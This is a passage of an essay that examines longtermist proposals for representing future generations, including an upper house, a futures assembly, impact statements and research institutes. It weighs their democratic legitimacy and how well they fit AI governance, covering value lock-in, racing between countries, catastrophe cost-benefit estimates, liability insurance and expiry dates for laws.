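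Few people would accept that a government may poison the groundwater of 2200 on the grounds that nobody in particular will be worse off. Schmidt and Barrett note that many philosophers think we at least owe it to future people, whoever they turn out to be, not to create them in conditions that violate their rights. But a duty to treat future people decently does not imply that they should have a share of political power. The all-affected principle would also give foreigners a say in many national laws. If it gave everyone an equal vote, people alive today would be a tiny minority. John and MacAskill avoid this by giving present and future people one house each, regardless of numbers.

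Even if future people should have a say, someone else has to speak for them. Beckman accepts that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without being authorised by the people represented. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, suggest asking whom future people could reasonably be expected to accept, much as a relative might decide what an unconscious patient would have wanted. They look for people who share the relevant experiences and are motivated to help, and conclude that the best representatives for climate policy come from communities that climate change is already harming. A house chosen by lot does badly on this test because it resembles the present population, and its members need not have experienced anything like what later generations will face.

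Schmidt and Barrett try to reconcile legitimacy with institutional longtermism, the view that institutions should often be judged in significant part by their expected long-term effects. They point out that measures against human extinction also protect people alive now, so citizens could accept them for ordinary reasons. They also cite a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and members of the public said the law should protect future people much more than it does.

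A bolder argument is that emergencies allow governments to do things that would normally be illegitimate, and that the number of future lives at risk makes our situation an emergency. Schmidt and Barrett are wary of this because the emergency would never end, and a government with permanent emergency powers could do lasting damage. They add that democracies have a better record than authoritarian states in many areas that matter to longtermists. Their case is strong for long-term policies that voters choose but much weaker for a house that could overrule voters, because people can want more protection for future generations without wanting anyone to have a veto on those generations' behalf.

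### Would the country still be a democracy?

Gregory and Maheshwari, replying to Schmidt and Barrett, argue that no such reconciliation is possible. They think institutional longtermism has five requirements:

- permanence, because projects that last for generations need bodies that nobody can dissolve;
- irreversibility, because a later government could otherwise undo the work;
- authority based on expertise, because forecasting the far future is so difficult;
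- insulation from voters, who pay the costs now and may never see the benefits;
- priority for future people, because there will be so many of them.

They argue that democracy depends on nearly the opposite. Officials must regularly face election, later majorities can reverse earlier decisions, rulers answer to people who live alongside them, and the future stays open to dispute. They then imagine replacing these features one at a time and conclude that the result is no longer a democracy, even if it still holds elections. They accept that this trade-off might be worthwhile, but want longtermists to acknowledge it.

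John and MacAskill conclude too quickly that longtermists need what would merely help them. One reader of their essay replied that a long-term policy still does some good even if a simple majority can repeal it. The reader added that longtermists have a reason to leave important decisions to later generations, who will probably know more.

John and MacAskill's three modest reforms have hardly any of the five features. Research institutes rely on experts, and the members of a futures assembly do not face voters, but neither body can make a government do anything, and a legislature could abolish either. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, argue similarly that ombudsmen fit better with democratic legitimacy because they cannot compel anyone. Hard liability for impact statements would be more troubling, since it would penalise elected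 legislators for their bills.

The upper house would not clearly give future people priority, because the lower house would also have a veto. Nor would experts rule, since most members would be ordinary citizens, though whoever helped write the long-term goals would have considerable influence. But voters could neither choose the upper house's members nor remove them. The pensions would make members accountable, but only decades later and to another unelected group.

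The veto would also make laws harder to reverse, which John and MacAskill do not discuss. If every law needs the consent of both houses, every repeal does too, and a newly elected majority in the lower house could not undo a law alone. The same rule would apply to a bill to weaken or abolish the upper house, unless the constitution provided another way. Many countries have two houses that can block each other, but voters can usually replace the members of at least the more powerful one. Here an unelected house would have equal power over legislation, so Gregory and Maheshwari's objection largely succeeds.

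Giving the house a weaker power would answer much of this objection. The strongest power that John's later chapter considers for an assembly is to delay a bill, subject to review by the courts or a supermajority of the legislature. Voters could also create the upper house by referendum and keep the right to abolish it the same way. John observes that people often vote for taxes and consumer rules that demand more of them than they would do voluntarily, so they might well agree to such a house.

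However, a house that voters can easily abolish is less likely to last the 30 years until its members' bonuses are due. In the earlier example, if the scheme's chance of survival fell from 80 to 50 percent, the $200,000 bonus would be worth about $23,000 today instead of $37,000. John's special auditors could restore some of that value, but only if members trusted that the government would still pay them for their work after abolishing their house.

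## What the case implies for governing AI

John and MacAskill's chapter never mentions AI. The connection comes from later longtermist writing, which treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction or of value lock-in, in which one set of values governs society for a very long time and cannot be revised. MacAskill discussed lock-in at length in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Schmidt and Barrett cite the book and add that if AI locks in a set of values, it is crucial to have good institutions when that happens.

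### AI and value lock-in

MacAskill's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but people can copy software exactly onto new machines. A government or company could therefore give AGI systems a set of goals and expect them to pursue those goals for as long as civilisation lasts. If the same values spread worldwide, no rival would remain to displace them. *AGI and lock in* similarly argues that AGI could sustain institutions with almost any values for at least millions of years. MacAskill told Patel in 2022 that he did not think such control was very likely this century, but put the chance at perhaps 10 percent.

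The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), replied that living forever does not keep anyone's values from changing, since cities and nations are roughly immortal and their values change a great deal. He thinks MacAskill's scenario requires a single power to take over the world while staying the same, which he doubts will happen.

MacAskill has since softened the claim. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, he says that lock-in is hard to define. He prefers to discuss events that could easily have gone another way but whose effects are expected to last for much of civilisation's lifetime. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it still makes early decisions about AI important.

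The book's political advice mostly aims to keep options open. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill favours free speech, fairly free migration and political experiments, perhaps in charter cities that would try out their own laws. Schmidt and Barrett cite the book in support of institutions that learn from such experiments. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls the charter-city idea quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive.

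Even if charter cities worked, such experiments would have limited use for AI. They are valuable when one place can fail and others can learn from the failure without being harmed by it. If a city with lax rules let a company build a system that nobody could control, the rest of the world would be at risk too. Experimenting with liability rules or ways of consulting the public would be safer.

### Is weak AI regulation a case of short-termism?

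If governments regulate AI too weakly, political short-termism is an obvious explanation, since investment and growth may arrive before the next election while the worst harms come later. But future people's lack of a vote explains less here than it does for nuclear waste, because many of the people at risk from AI are already voters.

Surveys have found that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI. These surveys do not show how much people would give up for safer AI, or whether they would change their vote over it. Still, a politician who opposed AI rules could not easily justify it by saying that the public doesn't care.

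Living people also have a strong financial case for more protection. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the combined chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85 percent over a decade. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures that they assume would cut this chance by 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

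- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

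The assumed 0.1-point cut in risk is a judgment, and it leaves little room for error because, counting only living Americans, the package would break even at about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the case much stronger. The AI measures, mainly research on safety and governance, are a small part of the package, at no more than $10 billion. With the same figures, they would pay for themselves by cutting the risk by 0.002 points.

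This is a good argument for spending more on AI safety, but it does not settle whether governments should slow AI down. Slower progress might delay new medicines, for example, and the calculation does not include that harm.

If the figures are roughly right, governments are neglecting their own voters as well as future generations. This neglect could still be short-termism, because the costs come first and the benefits later. But a government could correct much of it through ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving future people a representative. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists campaign for this approach, because voters would reject the sacrifices that a policy centred on the far future might require.

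### Competition, lobbying and uncertainty

Competition may explain hasty AI development better than impatience does. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to develop AI slowly or race. If both go slowly, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both race than when neither does. Even a government that cared deeply about the year 2300 could face this problem.

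MacAskill is somewhat hopeful about this problem. He argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that neither the US nor China could easily hide a sudden acceleration, so each could respond to the other's behaviour over time. In the example, if each country would punish cheating by racing from then on, going slowly is worthwhile as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Patience therefore helps only if there is a next round, and even a patient government might race if one sprint could bring permanent dominance.

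Companies face similar pressure. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a risky system.

Lobbying is only partly a problem of short-termism. John and MacAskill count politicians' dependence on firms among the causes of short-termism, but a company that plans decades ahead may still oppose rules that would reduce its profits.

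Uncertainty is a more respectable reason for delay. Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AGI at 10 percent over a century. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. A minister who waits for better evidence is not necessarily neglecting the future, though waiting is risky when the technology is changing quickly.

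Neglect of future generations is therefore probably a minor cause of weak AI regulation. Competition looks more important, and none of the four reforms would do much about it.

### Which reforms could act in time?

Schmidt and Barrett distinguish targeted reforms, which address particular dangers such as engineered pandemics, from broad ones, which improve decisions or values more generally. They also distinguish urgent reforms, which governments could adopt soon, from patient ones, which may take a very long time. Targeted reforms make more sense when people are confident about what will help, and urgent ones when the present is unusually important. John and MacAskill's four reforms are all broad. Three are meant for immediate use, and the fourth, an upper house, is patient.

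AI is a hard case because important decisions may be due soon but nobody can be confident which rules will work. That favours reforms that governments can adopt quickly and revise often.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that AI policy may need frequent revision. They show that AI models have quickly been getting better at carrying out cyberattacks. But members of the assembly John proposes in his later work would spend about a year just learning the job.

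Pensions judged after 30 years are even less suitable. If members approved a bad AI rule in 2027, the verdict would come in 2057, far too late to correct it. The prospect of a bonus could still influence them in 2027, but it would add little incentive to prevent AI from killing everyone, because members already want to avoid their own deaths.

### From narrow rules to international projects

Compulsory liability insurance for dangerous biology laboratories, the narrow rule that MacAskill recommended to Patel, would have an effect much sooner. Insurance makes a laboratory pay now for harm it might cause later. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. A laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that costly would owe a premium of at least $160 million a year, which it could reduce by becoming safer.

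Governments could require similar insurance from AI developers. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to help them set a price, and none could pay out trillions of dollars. Governments could cap the liability, but then the premium would not reflect the risk of the disasters that longtermists worry about most.

MacAskill's recent proposals are much more ambitious. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he worries that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could become something like a world government. He would prefer that a group of countries develop it, or one country in which power is widely distributed. He also suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A January 2026 series on an international AGI project, listed on his Forethought page, includes *AGI and World Government*, written with Rose Hadshar, and *A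 global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*.

These proposals focus more on dividing power among living people than on representing future people. They also deal with rivalry between countries, which John and MacAskill's proposed changes to national government barely address.

### How hard should AI rules be to repeal?

AI safety rules that are easy to repeal may not last. A rule with a 10 percent chance of repeal each year has a 35 percent chance of surviving for ten years. But if a rule is very hard to repeal, later generations may be stuck with its mistakes. Gregory and Maheshwari imagine a constitutional amendment that requires a 90 percent majority to change AI safety protocols. Citizens in 2075 would have to follow the judgment of people in 2025, even if most of them thought it was wrong.

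MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox", because society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He hopes that a credible guarantee against value lock-in would reduce the pressure to race, since nobody would need to be first. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could end up locking in its own. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent.

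As a partial answer, MacAskill proposes in his 2025 essay that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. His main precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite network that countries set up under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and the terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join.

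MacAskill thinks expiry dates for laws are especially useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that even as a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like. A twenty-year limit is long for AI, but he also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

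Expiry dates suit grants of power better than safety rules. If legislators cannot agree on renewal, an AGI project's powers lapse, which is fairly safe. But a ban on releasing untested systems would lapse the same way, and a company that dislikes the ban would only have to keep legislators deadlocked. It would be better to require regular reviews of safety rules and keep each rule in force until legislators replace it. Legislators could also make the basic duty to test powerful systems fairly hard to repeal while letting regulators update the tests, since a particular test may be obsolete within a year but the duty will probably remain sensible for much longer.

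### How well the four reforms fit AI

Of John and MacAskill's proposals, research institutes are the best suited to governing AI. Governments can create them without changing the constitution, and up-to-date information is especially valuable when a technology changes this fast. The UK AI Security Institute already does much of this work, although its tests concern present dangers more than distant generations. An AI institute would also need access to models that companies have not released, which John and MacAskill's design does not provide. A government could still ignore the institute's findings, so it would need a duty to respond to them within weeks or months.

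Impact statements would be more useful if they applied to AI companies instead of bills. A statement on every bill would slow new AI laws without covering the decisions that create the risk. Governments could require a company to publish one before training or releasing a powerful system, much as a property developer must assess environmental damage before building.

A futures assembly would be too slow to judge whether a particular model is safe, but it could help with questions on which engineers have no special authority, such as whose values AI systems should follow. It would also partly answer Schliesser's objection, because a cross-section of the public would help make these decisions.

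Of the proposed reforms, the upper house is the least suited to governing AI. Its veto could protect a good AI law from repeal, but it could also block changes to a bad one. The house also could not bind other countries, so the government would still have to negotiate an agreement with its rivals and find a way to check that they kept it.
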